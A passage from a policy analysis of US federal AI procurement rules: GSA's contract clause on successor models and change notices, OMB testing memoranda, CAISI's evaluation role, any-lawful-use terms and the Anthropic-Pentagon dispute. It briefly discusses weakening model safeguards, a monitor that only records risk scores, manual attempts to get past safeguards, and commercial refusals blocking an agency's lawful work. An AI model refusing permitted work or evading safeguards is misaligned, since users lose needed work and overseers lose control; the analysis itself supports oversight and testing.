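GSA's 30-day minimum is counted back from an old model's retirement and keeps that model available while the agency examines its successor. The Pentagon's 30-day criterion instead favours suppliers that enable deployment of a new model within 30 days of its public release.

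Both requirements can apply when a military office orders a chatbot through a GSA contract. The office can usually satisfy both by running two models at once. The new model becomes available by day 30, and the supplier keeps the old one until the window ends. This is difficult when a platform can offer only one model at a time, because adding the new one means removing the old one.

Let *a* be the number of days between public release and the day the office gets access to the new model. For a major version, the old model should stay until at least day *a* + 30. A single-model platform can meet the Pentagon's date only if

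***a* + 30 ≤ 30**, which means ***a* ≤ 0**.

The office therefore needs access on or before the day of public release. For a minor version the condition is *a* + 15 ≤ 30, so access can come as late as day 15.

In the illustrative time budget from earlier, installation takes four days and security review ten, so *a* is 14. A minor version could then replace the old model on day 29, one day before the Pentagon's limit, but a major version could not replace it until day 44, two weeks late. Access before public release would help, provided the parties agreed to count days spent testing on the supplier's own computers towards the window.

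If the office puts the major version into use on day 30, staff will rely on it for two weeks before the evaluation window closes, even when both models can run together. The window then lets the office go back to the old model but no longer ensures a test before use. That may be good enough for drafting letters, but for work whose effects nobody can reverse, the office should keep using the old model until the tests are finished.

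The conflict comes mostly from incentives. A supplier meets the Pentagon's criterion by offering the model on time, even if the office then takes longer to test it. But a programme leader whom the department ranks by speed has little reason to take that extra time.

### Notice of harmful changes

Suppliers also alter models without replacing them, for example by changing a safety filter or the hidden instructions that accompany each request. Under the final clause, a supplier must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and the negative effects found.

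This duty could reveal changes that an agency would otherwise miss, since the model's name and price may stay the same. It also applies when the supplier loosens safeguards on purpose. A company that retrained a model to refuse fewer requests would have reduced a behavioural constraint and, if the reduction was material, would have to explain why.

But the notice may arrive weeks after the change, because the seven days begin when the supplier identifies the problem. Suppose a supplier changes a filter on day 0, notices on day 20 that summaries have become less accurate, and writes to the benefits agency on day 27. The supplier would have complied fully, but at 300 letters per working day, caseworkers would already have handled about 5,700 letters with the worse model.

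A supplier that seldom tests its changes will find fewer problems and send fewer notices. The clause could correct this incentive to test less by requiring the supplier to run a basic set of tests before each change and send the agency the results, good or bad.

The parties may disagree about what is material. OpenAI predicted a rise in forbidden sexual content for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supplier could describe that rise as two extra replies in 10,000, while an agency running a service for children could describe it as a 40 per cent increase. An order can settle this in advance by giving a threshold for each measure the agency cares about.

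The final clause separately gives suppliers 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself. A supplier that realised it had missed the seven-day deadline might therefore have to report that as a violation.

### The government's own tests

Will reports that the final version gives the government the right to run "automated assessments" of the model. These can cover safety, truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government wants to check. The government can use its own benchmarks and test the system as deployed and configured for its users. The supplier must make best efforts to provide tools and interfaces for this, whereas the March draft required the supplier to provide them.

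Testing the deployed system matters because its safeguards may differ from those on the developer's public website. Zava recommends trying the testing route during a pilot, before the buyer has to rely on it.

The government also needs to keep its test questions out of the supplier's training data. The March draft classed the government's benchmarks and test methods as government data, which suppliers may not use for training. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft's definition of government data included everything the government submits to the model. That would cover test questions, which reach the model as ordinary prompts. An agency should still write protection for its benchmarks into the order, since a supplier's engineers may see test prompts when they investigate a technical fault.

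The word "automated" narrows the right considerably. The right clearly covers a program that sends 10,000 questions overnight, but it may not cover experts who spend two weeks trying to get past the safeguards by hand, which many suppliers' ordinary usage policies restrict. An agency that wants such attack testing should ask for explicit permission. It needs no special right to watch how caseworkers use the summaries, because that is ordinary use of the product.

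The government can also ask for documents, which the March draft listed as system cards, known biases and limitations, performance metrics, and the supplier's methods of testing for certain faults. In June, GSA added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). These terms give agencies more than they can usually demand on the commercial route. But the March list covered only existing commercial documentation, so it would not have required suppliers to run new tests.

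For AI agents, the final clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded, the sources it retrieved and the choice of model for each step. If an agent handling benefits claims wrongly closed one, this summary could show investigators that it had opened the wrong file, but not why. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records. If a required capability does not exist at the time of award, the supplier may use best efforts to develop it and offer an interim substitute.

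### Suspension and the cost of leaving

The March and June drafts allowed the government to suspend use of a system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final clause allows it to suspend use of the model "at any time", so an agency does not have to prove a fault first. This helps in an emergency, when staff may see alarming output hours or days before anyone can explain it.

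The quoted sentence gives a right to stop using the model but not to stop paying for it, so the subscription fee could continue during an investigation, as it could under the standard commercial clause. An agency can prevent this by adding one sentence to the order, stating that the fee is suspended whenever use is suspended.

An agency that leaves its supplier altogether faces decommissioning costs, which can include moving its data, reconnecting other software and retraining staff. The March draft made the supplier liable for all reasonable decommissioning costs, but only if the agency terminated the contract for breach of the "unbiased AI principles", requirements on political neutrality and truthfulness from a 2025 executive order. A supplier whose model was politically neutral but gave dangerous medical advice would have owed nothing under that paragraph.

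The June draft capped the liability at a percentage that the contracting officer would fill in, and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. The final clause sets the cap at 25 per cent of the affected order. Will describes it as applying after a termination for cause and does not mention the unbiased AI principles.

On a $400,000 order, the supplier would pay at most $100,000. If the agency spent $160,000 to leave, it would cover the remaining $60,000 itself. The capped payment is least useful when a supplier charges very little to attract customers. On a $1 introductory order, it would be at most 25 cents, even if thousands of employees had come to depend on the model.

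### What happens after a failed test

The clause gives agencies the right to test but doesn't require them to, so an agency that never runs a benchmark still complies. As Zava puts it, "Without your own suite, an evaluation window is just a countdown." A suite is a prepared set of test cases with a method for marking them, and small agencies may have nobody who can write one.

The final clause also sets no pass mark. Suppose the benefits agency runs 1,000 old letters through a successor model and finds invented facts in 40 of the summaries. It can suspend use at once, but its other remedies depend on whether the supplier has broken a term of the contract. The clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, and a supplier could do that and still produce a model with a 4 per cent error rate. If the agency terminated for cause and lost the resulting dispute, it would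 owe the payments due on a termination for convenience.

If the agency's order allowed invented facts in no more than five of 1,000 summaries on its private test set, the same result would clearly fail to meet the contract. The agency could reject the model, withhold payment and, after a notice to cure, terminate for cause. GSA could have required each ordering agency to choose a test and a pass mark, or to record why it had not. It could hardly have set one pass mark for every use, because an error rate that is tolerable in a draft press release may be unacceptable in a medical summary.

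The largest gap in the clause is that it guarantees no time to evaluate the first model. The evaluation window opens only when a supplier replaces a model, and it gives the agency at least 15 days with the replacement. But the agency knows least about the product at the start, when staff have no habit of checking its output and there is no older version to fall back on. An agency can create its own window by setting a later acceptance date in the order, then configure the system as its users will have it and test it before giving staff access.

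The agency would have to negotiate such additions with each supplier. The March draft expressly allowed the parties to an order to supplement or revise the terms on successor models and change notices by agreement. An agency could have used this to extend the window to 60 days, but an agency in a hurry could also have agreed to shorten it to five.

### Objections and what GSA changed

Suppliers' first complaint was that the March draft was too broad. It covered AI that contractors merely used in their work, so a company that drafted a training manual with a chatbot might have had to meet all of the clause's duties. In its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, asked GSA to exclude incidental use. GSA largely agreed, and the final clause applies only when the government is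 buying the AI. The narrower scope makes sense for the evaluation window, since an agency has little reason to spend 30 days evaluating a model it will never use.

The same association, writing in August as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, raised the harder objection that most contractors integrate or use other companies' models and do not control them. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noted the burden of answering for providers that have no contract with the government. To address this problem, the June draft had divided suppliers into four roles, such as developer and integrator, with separate duties for each.

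The industry disagreed about who should carry the duties instead. The Business Software Alliance (2026) wanted GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop models. Nvidia, which publishes models for others to run, argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA's final text is closer to Nvidia's position. It drops the four roles and passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible but need only use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors.

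Nvidia's principle is sound for data protection, because a company that never receives the government's data cannot leak it. It works less well for safety. The developer usually knows the most about a model's weaknesses, but if an integrator runs a published model on its own computers, the developer may not have to tell the government about serious faults it discovers. However, the integrator has its own copy of the model and can keep the old version running for as long as the agency needs, which a reseller of a hosted service cannot do.

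The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased introduction, but GSA put the clause into effect three weeks after announcing it. Will (2026) recalls in *‘Hallelujah’*, a report on reactions to the final text, that Palantir had called for GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but still thought several parts could discourage companies from selling to the government.

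If strict terms drive away the best suppliers, agencies may end up with worse and perhaps less safe models. But the evaluation window should be among the easier duties for a large developer to meet. In the Sonnet example, Anthropic gave all its developers 61 days' notice, about twice the clause's minimum, without a government contract requiring it.

Civil-liberties groups were more concerned about political control of model outputs than about the burden on suppliers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) jointly objected to the unbiased AI principles in the drafts. GSA replaced the list of principles and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements with the duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington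 University, responded to the removal with "Hallelujah", the word quoted in Will's title. She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

Suppliers must still provide documents tied to the unbiased AI principles on request, although the clause no longer lists them. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT warned that an official could still use the accuracy duty to pressure a supplier, but considered the final version much less open to political abuse than the drafts. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the supplier.

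The final clause adds to this risk by letting the government suspend a model at any time. An official could run an unpublished test for ideological content, announce that the model had failed and suspend it, and the supplier would have little basis for a challenge. The same broad powers are valuable when a model is giving dangerous advice. Agencies could reduce the potential for abuse by publishing what each test measures, how they score it and what result leads to suspension, while keeping the questions private. Suppliers would then know the standard they had to meet, and agencies would find it harder to present a politically motivated suspension as a safety measure.

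## Assessment duties on the buying agency

GSA's clause allows an agency to test a language model but does not require it to. For US civilian agencies, the duty to test comes from memoranda by OMB, the White House budget office. These memoranda bind officials but not suppliers, so an agency can be required to fully assess a model even when its supplier has no obligation to help.

On April 3, 2025, OMB issued the two main memoranda, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) (M-25-21), on how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) (M-25-22), on how they buy it. These replaced memoranda from 2024. M-24-10 had required minimum safeguards by December 1, 2024 for AI that affected people's rights or safety, subject to extensions and waivers. Its companion on purchasing, OMB's *Advancing the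 Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), had required agencies to bring contracts for such AI into compliance by the same date.

### Which uses count as high-impact

M-25-21 requires testing only for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, access to government services, health, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding claims for benefits. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

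The benefits agency's tool for summarising letters is a borderline case. Caseworkers make the decisions, but human oversight does not by itself exclude a use from the category. The summary is a principal basis for the decision if caseworkers decide claims from it and seldom open the letter, but probably not if they read every letter and use the summaries only for sorting. The classification can therefore become wrong without any change to the software, for instance when the caseload doubles and caseworkers stop reading the letters.

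The two memoranda also describe high-impact AI in slightly different words. M-25-22 refers to M-25-21 for the definition but calls such AI "the primary basis" for a decision, where M-25-21 uses "principal". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a purchasing official who reads only M-25-22 may exclude systems that M-25-21 counts as high-impact.

Hiring shows how open the category is to interpretation. The Office of Personnel Management advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate applicants likely falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That can be consistent with OMB's list if a recruiter actually evaluates each applicant, but a recruiter with 800 applications and a ranked list will probably rely on the ranking. All of the testing duties in M-25-21 depend on this classification, so a narrow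 reading removes them for every system it excludes.

### What the agency must do before use

For a high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. It must also complete an impact assessment covering the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, what the model can do, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep human oversight, and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal.

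The signature makes one person answerable, unlike most of the contract terms described so far. But M-25-21 sets no pass mark. If the tool omits a material fact from 5 per cent of letters, an official can record that figure, judge the risk acceptable and sign. OMB tells agencies to stop using AI when they cannot adequately mitigate its risks, but lets them decide what counts as adequate mitigation.

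The assessment must also provide for retesting after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Switching to a successor model will often meet that definition, but the agency may have to test the new model to find out.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices, including for AI already in use. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. There are two exceptions:

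- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. Participants should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB gives no maximum number of users or months.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that it is still valid.

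Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers but not of their pilot certifications, so an agency that wants to avoid attention has a reason to call its project a pilot. Unlike M-24-10, M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions, and being behind schedule is not by itself grounds for a waiver.

Neither memorandum covers AI used as a component of a national security system, a category that includes intelligence systems and systems for commanding troops. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes attacks that could injure people, but most military examples fall under this exemption. The Pentagon must still follow M-25-21 for ordinary administrative software, though it does not have to publish an inventory of its AI. Its weapons are subject to the separate testing rules described earlier.

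### What M-25-22 puts into the contract

While comparing offers, agencies must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". This goes further than Part 12 of the acquisition regulation, which does not prompt buyers to run safety tests. The contract must then provide for compliance with M-25-21 and let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter.

Suppliers must give the agency "the access and time necessary" to complete an independent evaluation. This requirement is the closest thing in US civilian policy to a general evaluation window, and unlike GSA's clause, it can cover the first model an agency buys. However, it does not set a number of days. If the benefits agency needs ten working days for its trial with caseworkers, it should write that into the contract, because a supplier could otherwise argue that three were enough.

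The agency can instead let the supplier do the testing, if officials monitor it closely and require results detailed enough to reproduce where practicable. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the supplier go back to the old version if the new version fails.

Under M-25-22, the supplier should not have access to the data for an independent evaluation. However, M-25-21 suggests that an agency without access to the model's code, weights or data can give its evaluation data to the supplier and obtain the results. If the benefits agency hands over its only set of 1,000 test letters, it has none left for an independent check. It could remove the claimants' personal details, send 500 letters to the supplier and keep the other 500 private.

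M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to options exercised after that date. Its terms are subject to existing law and policy, including the commercial buying rules. Those rules discourage contracting officers from asking for more than the supplier customarily provides, which may conflict with OMB's instruction to obtain access. GSA's class deviation eases this conflict for language models, but not for other kinds of AI.

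M-25-22 does not cover AI features inside common commercial products, such as text suggestions in a word processor. But the duties in M-25-21 depend on how an agency uses AI, so an agency could have to assess a feature that it bought without any testing terms.

The Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and suppliers can struggle to tell when in a purchase to carry out risk and impact assessments. M-25-22 calls for an initial judgement about high-impact use when the agency writes its requirement. M-25-21 requires the finished assessment only before deployment, by which point the agency has usually chosen its supplier and lost much of its bargaining power.

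### The "unbiased AI" rules

In December 2025, OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out an executive order that President Trump signed that July, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images, and requires agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

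M-26-04 applies to nearly every language model an agency buys, whether or not the use is high-impact. It exempts models under free open-source licences and national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to the latter. Solicitations must ask for an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency can also ask for bias evaluations, the hidden instructions given to the model and any changes a reseller has made. As Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out, the memorandum only requires suppliers to provide information and does not prohibit any particular model.

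Some of that information, especially system cards, is useful for safety. OMB allows agencies to use it more broadly when comparing offers if the solicitation includes suitable criteria, so an agency could score suppliers on safety evidence that it already has to collect.

Under M-26-04, agencies should also label the neutrality and truthfulness requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract when a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Neither April 2025 memorandum has such an instruction for safety testing. In effect, OMB has tied payment more closely to political neutrality than to whether a model is dangerous. The truth-seeking principle narrows the difference somewhat, since a model that regularly invents facts would violate it. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

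### How the Energy Department turned policy into contract language

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to the department's contracting officers. It is dated May 8, 2026, about eight weeks after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. It applies when AI is a predominant part of the purchase, and sets out roughly this sequence:

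1. The contracting officer records whether the purchase includes AI.
2. Before the solicitation, the office that wants the system completes an impact assessment and rates the impact as low, moderate or high. For small purchases under simplified procedures, it can do this any time before award.
3. The solicitation sets minimum accuracy and performance thresholds, requires a plan for testing and reducing bias, and includes criteria for comparing how well suppliers control risk.
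4. Before a high-impact award, the chief AI officer agrees in writing, lawyers review the purchase and cybersecurity officials approve it. A privacy officer reviews it where relevant.
5. Before use, the system undergoes tests for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness.

Doing the first assessment before the solicitation lets the department find out what evidence it needs while suppliers are still competing. That assessment can cover the use and its possible harms, but nobody knows yet which model will win, so the department has to update it with facts about the chosen model.

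Under the clause attached to the letter, the government is obliged to accept and pay for deliverables only if the supplier complies with the unbiased AI principles and the transparency duties. If the supplier does not fix a violation within a set period, the department can withhold payment or suspend some of the AI's functions. The supplier must also give advance written notice of material changes likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety, whereas GSA's seven-day notice can arrive after the change.

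The payment condition covers safety only in part. A supplier that refused to document its model's known risks could go unpaid, but one that documented a serious danger and did not fix it would still meet the transparency duty. The clause also omits the pre-use tests in step 5, so failing them is a breach only if the contracting officer puts the pass marks in the statement of work. The contractor runs the bias evaluations itself and gives the department summary results on request.

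The department excluded the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories, because it had not settled how the rules should apply to research. It promised further guidance.

### Who does the testing

OMB's memoranda leave testing to each agency, but two central bodies can help. One is GSA, which runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. The other is CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which is part of the standards institute NIST. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes an agreement the two bodies signed in March 2026. According to GSA, CAISI supplies tools and advice on methods, which help GSA evaluate advanced models and test them in real federal work. The two bodies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

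This could save the benefits agency from inventing its own test method, but the agency would still have to supply the letters, decide how many errors it can tolerate and judge the results. Neither body's announcement mentions a budget, staff numbers or any power to stop a purchase. USAi began as a free service, but GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that GSA plans to charge for it. Fees could pay for more testing but could also deter the small agencies that most need help.

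CAISI's better-known work is testing models for the companies that develop them. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that build on earlier partnerships. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

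CAISI's evaluations serve a different purpose from an agency's own. They concentrate on national security risks, and developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The benefits agency will use a version with safeguards, for a task CAISI has not tested. CAISI's agreements are with the developers, so they give a contracting officer no right to the results.

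The centre is small for the work it could be asked to do. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also had an unsettled year. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's head took over as acting director. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

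That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent. Critics told the Associated Press that politics might influence the centre's findings, while others thought the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which is a more immediate problem for buyers because they cannot reuse its new evaluations.

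Congress may establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. A House committee advanced a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

More shared tests are also becoming available. Scale has released DualChem, a benchmark made through a partnership with CAISSI to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a separate NIST programme will grade models in selected areas using "exclusive data". A chemistry benchmark would help an agency whose scientists handle toxic substances but would be almost useless to one that pays benefits.

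### What compliance records can show

M-25-21 requires each agency, apart from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, to publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers and of its decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, or state that it has none. OMB can ask for evidence that the agency has put the required practices in place.

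Agencies write these records about themselves, so low numbers are hard to interpret. An agency with no waivers may have tested everything properly, or it may have classified its riskiest tools as only supporting a human decision. The Office of Personnel Management's advice on hiring would tend to reduce the number of high-impact uses in the inventories without making any tool safer.

GAO or an inspector general could learn more by sampling high-impact systems and comparing three dates for each: when the agency received access for testing, when the official signed the assessment, and when staff began using the tool. A signature dated after first use would show that the test had not informed the decision to use the tool. The auditor would also need to read the contract, because an assessment can look complete even if the supplier refused to answer half the questions.

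### When the contract gives the agency no access

Suppose the benefits agency bought its summarising tool from a reseller on August 1, 2025, when M-25-22 did not yet apply, for $240,000 a year on the developer's customary terms. The agency decides the use is high-impact and, in February 2026, asks for a description of the training data and the developer's test results. The reseller does not have them, and the developer, which has no contract with the agency, declines to provide them. OMB anticipated this in M-26-04, writing that information from resellers depends on the developer's willingness to collaborate.

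The agency can still send the tool old letters and study the summaries, which M-25-21 accepts as an alternative method. It could measure how often the tool omits a material fact, and whether it treats two letters differently when only the claimant's name has changed. It could not find out whether the model had seen similar letters in training, so it would have to guess when completing the part of the impact assessment about data quality. If the licence also restricted attempts to get past the safeguards, the agency could not test the safeguards either.

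A waiver would be difficult to justify at first, because missing documents are not a permitted ground. The chief AI officer would have to find that compliance would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. That becomes easier to argue the longer caseworkers have relied on the tool, so an agency that adopts AI widely before assessing it has a better case for a waiver than one that assesses it first.

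If the agency cannot comply and has no waiver, it must stop using the tool by April 3. The reseller has not breached the contract, so the agency would either pay about $80,000 for the four months through July or terminate for convenience and pay what it owes under that clause. The official who must decide whether to accept this cost or call the tool a "pilot" may well be the one who bought it.

The agency will have more leverage when the option to renew comes up in August. M-25-22 now requires the agency to obtain access and time for testing in the renewed contract, and the reseller will lose the business if it cannot persuade the developer to cooperate.

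## Contract terms on permitted uses and supplier safeguards

A safety test covers a particular model, with particular safeguards, doing particular kinds of work. If the contract lets the agency or the supplier change any of these afterward, the results of even a thorough test become weaker evidence about the system's safety.

### How a change in terms weakens a test

Suppose a military headquarters is choosing a model. Its evaluators test the supplier's commercial version with 400 questions about the effects of weapons. The model answers 12 and refuses the rest, so the evaluators report that it complies with 3 per cent of risky requests. The headquarters then asks for fewer refusals, and the supplier delivers a version that answers 380 of the same questions.

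The 3 per cent figure is now wrong, and the refusals also hid the model's unreliability from the headquarters, because nobody can check an answer that the model does not give. Suppose one answer in ten contains a serious error, such as a blast radius that is far too small. Among 12 answers, the evaluators could expect about one error, and they had a 28 per cent chance of seeing none. The delivered version would make about 38 such errors on the same questions.

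Whether the other results still hold depends on how the supplier removed the refusals. If it switched off a separate filter that blocked certain requests, the model itself is unchanged, and a good result on planning supply convoys should still be valid. If it retrained the model to refuse less, the evaluators need to repeat at least a sample of the convoy tests, in case the retraining had side effects.

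Amending a contract's term on permitted uses does not change the software. If an amendment let the headquarters use the model to rank targets, the convoy results would still be correct, but neither they nor a safety case for the original use would cover the new use.

| Change after the test | What the old results still cover | What needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier switches off a filter | Requests the filter never blocked | Requests it used to block |
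| Supplier retrains the model to refuse less | Nothing for certain | The newly answered requests, and a sample of everything else |
| Contract permits a new use | All the old uses | The new use |
| Supplier installs a successor model | Nothing for certain | Every use, starting with the riskiest |

As with OpenAI's Astra, the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude differ between versions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version: training that makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitor can only record risk scores, not intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

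Commercial safeguards can be too restrictive for government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

### The any-lawful-use directive

An any-lawful-use term lets the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's usage policy prohibits. Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 told the under secretary for research and engineering to add standard any-lawful-use language to the Pentagon's contracts for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), a military use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard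 that applies to force in general. But the memorandum did not explicitly withdraw the department's older preference for meaningful human control, so commanders could disagree about what that preference still requires.

The Pentagon had not released its standard wording by February, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), and it is unclear how many contracts contained the term by July 8, when the 180 days ran out. Officials had to negotiate the term into existing agreements. In the best-documented case, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for it in the fall of 2025, before the memorandum existed, and eventually set a deadline of February 27, more than four months before the 180 days ended.

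Nobody can test a model for every lawful purpose, so a contract term allowing any lawful use covers many uses that no evaluator has examined. The term does not require the Pentagon to start any of them, and the Pentagon could require its own staff to test each new use first. But the Barrier Removal Board could probably waive that rule.

### GSA's draft licence

GSA released its March draft clause a week after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. The draft would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose, extending the Pentagon's idea to civilian agencies. It would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies.

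The wording on refusals had the larger effect on testing because it concerned the model's behaviour as well as the customer's rights. Suppose the benefits agency's tool declines to guess from a letter whether a claimant is mentally ill. The supplier may have trained it to decline as a matter of policy, because the model guesses badly, or both, and the agency cannot tell which from the refusal alone. A supplier that wanted to be sure of complying would probably have removed such refusals from its government version, and its published test results would then have been for a different product from the one the government used.

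GSA understandably wanted to keep agencies from discovering halfway through a caseload that a supplier prohibits a lawful task. The disease-control agency's experience shows that this can happen to a public body with a legitimate purpose.

The final clause most clearly keeps the provision that overrides conflicting supplier policies. This provision overrides a supplier's ban on a use only if the rest of the contract permits that use, because otherwise there is no conflict. An agency that needs a use its supplier normally forbids should name that use in the order and test the model for it. The duty to report weakened guardrails also helps, because the agency learns from such a notice that its old results on refusals are out of date.

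### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

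The disagreement began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", including by contractors. Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Starting December 4, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

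Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The district court later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

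Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform.

The formal designation followed on March 3 and relied on two laws. In a four-page supporting memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and that its leadership had once questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very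 close here."

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because a different court reviews decisions under each law. The California district court blocked the government's measures on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The two courts then reached opposite results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) attributes this largely to differences between the two laws.

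| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Relevant conduct | Sabotage or other subversion | Manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
| Hostile purpose needed | Yes | No |
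| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But the courts reached very different conclusions about why the Pentagon had acted and gave different weight to testing.

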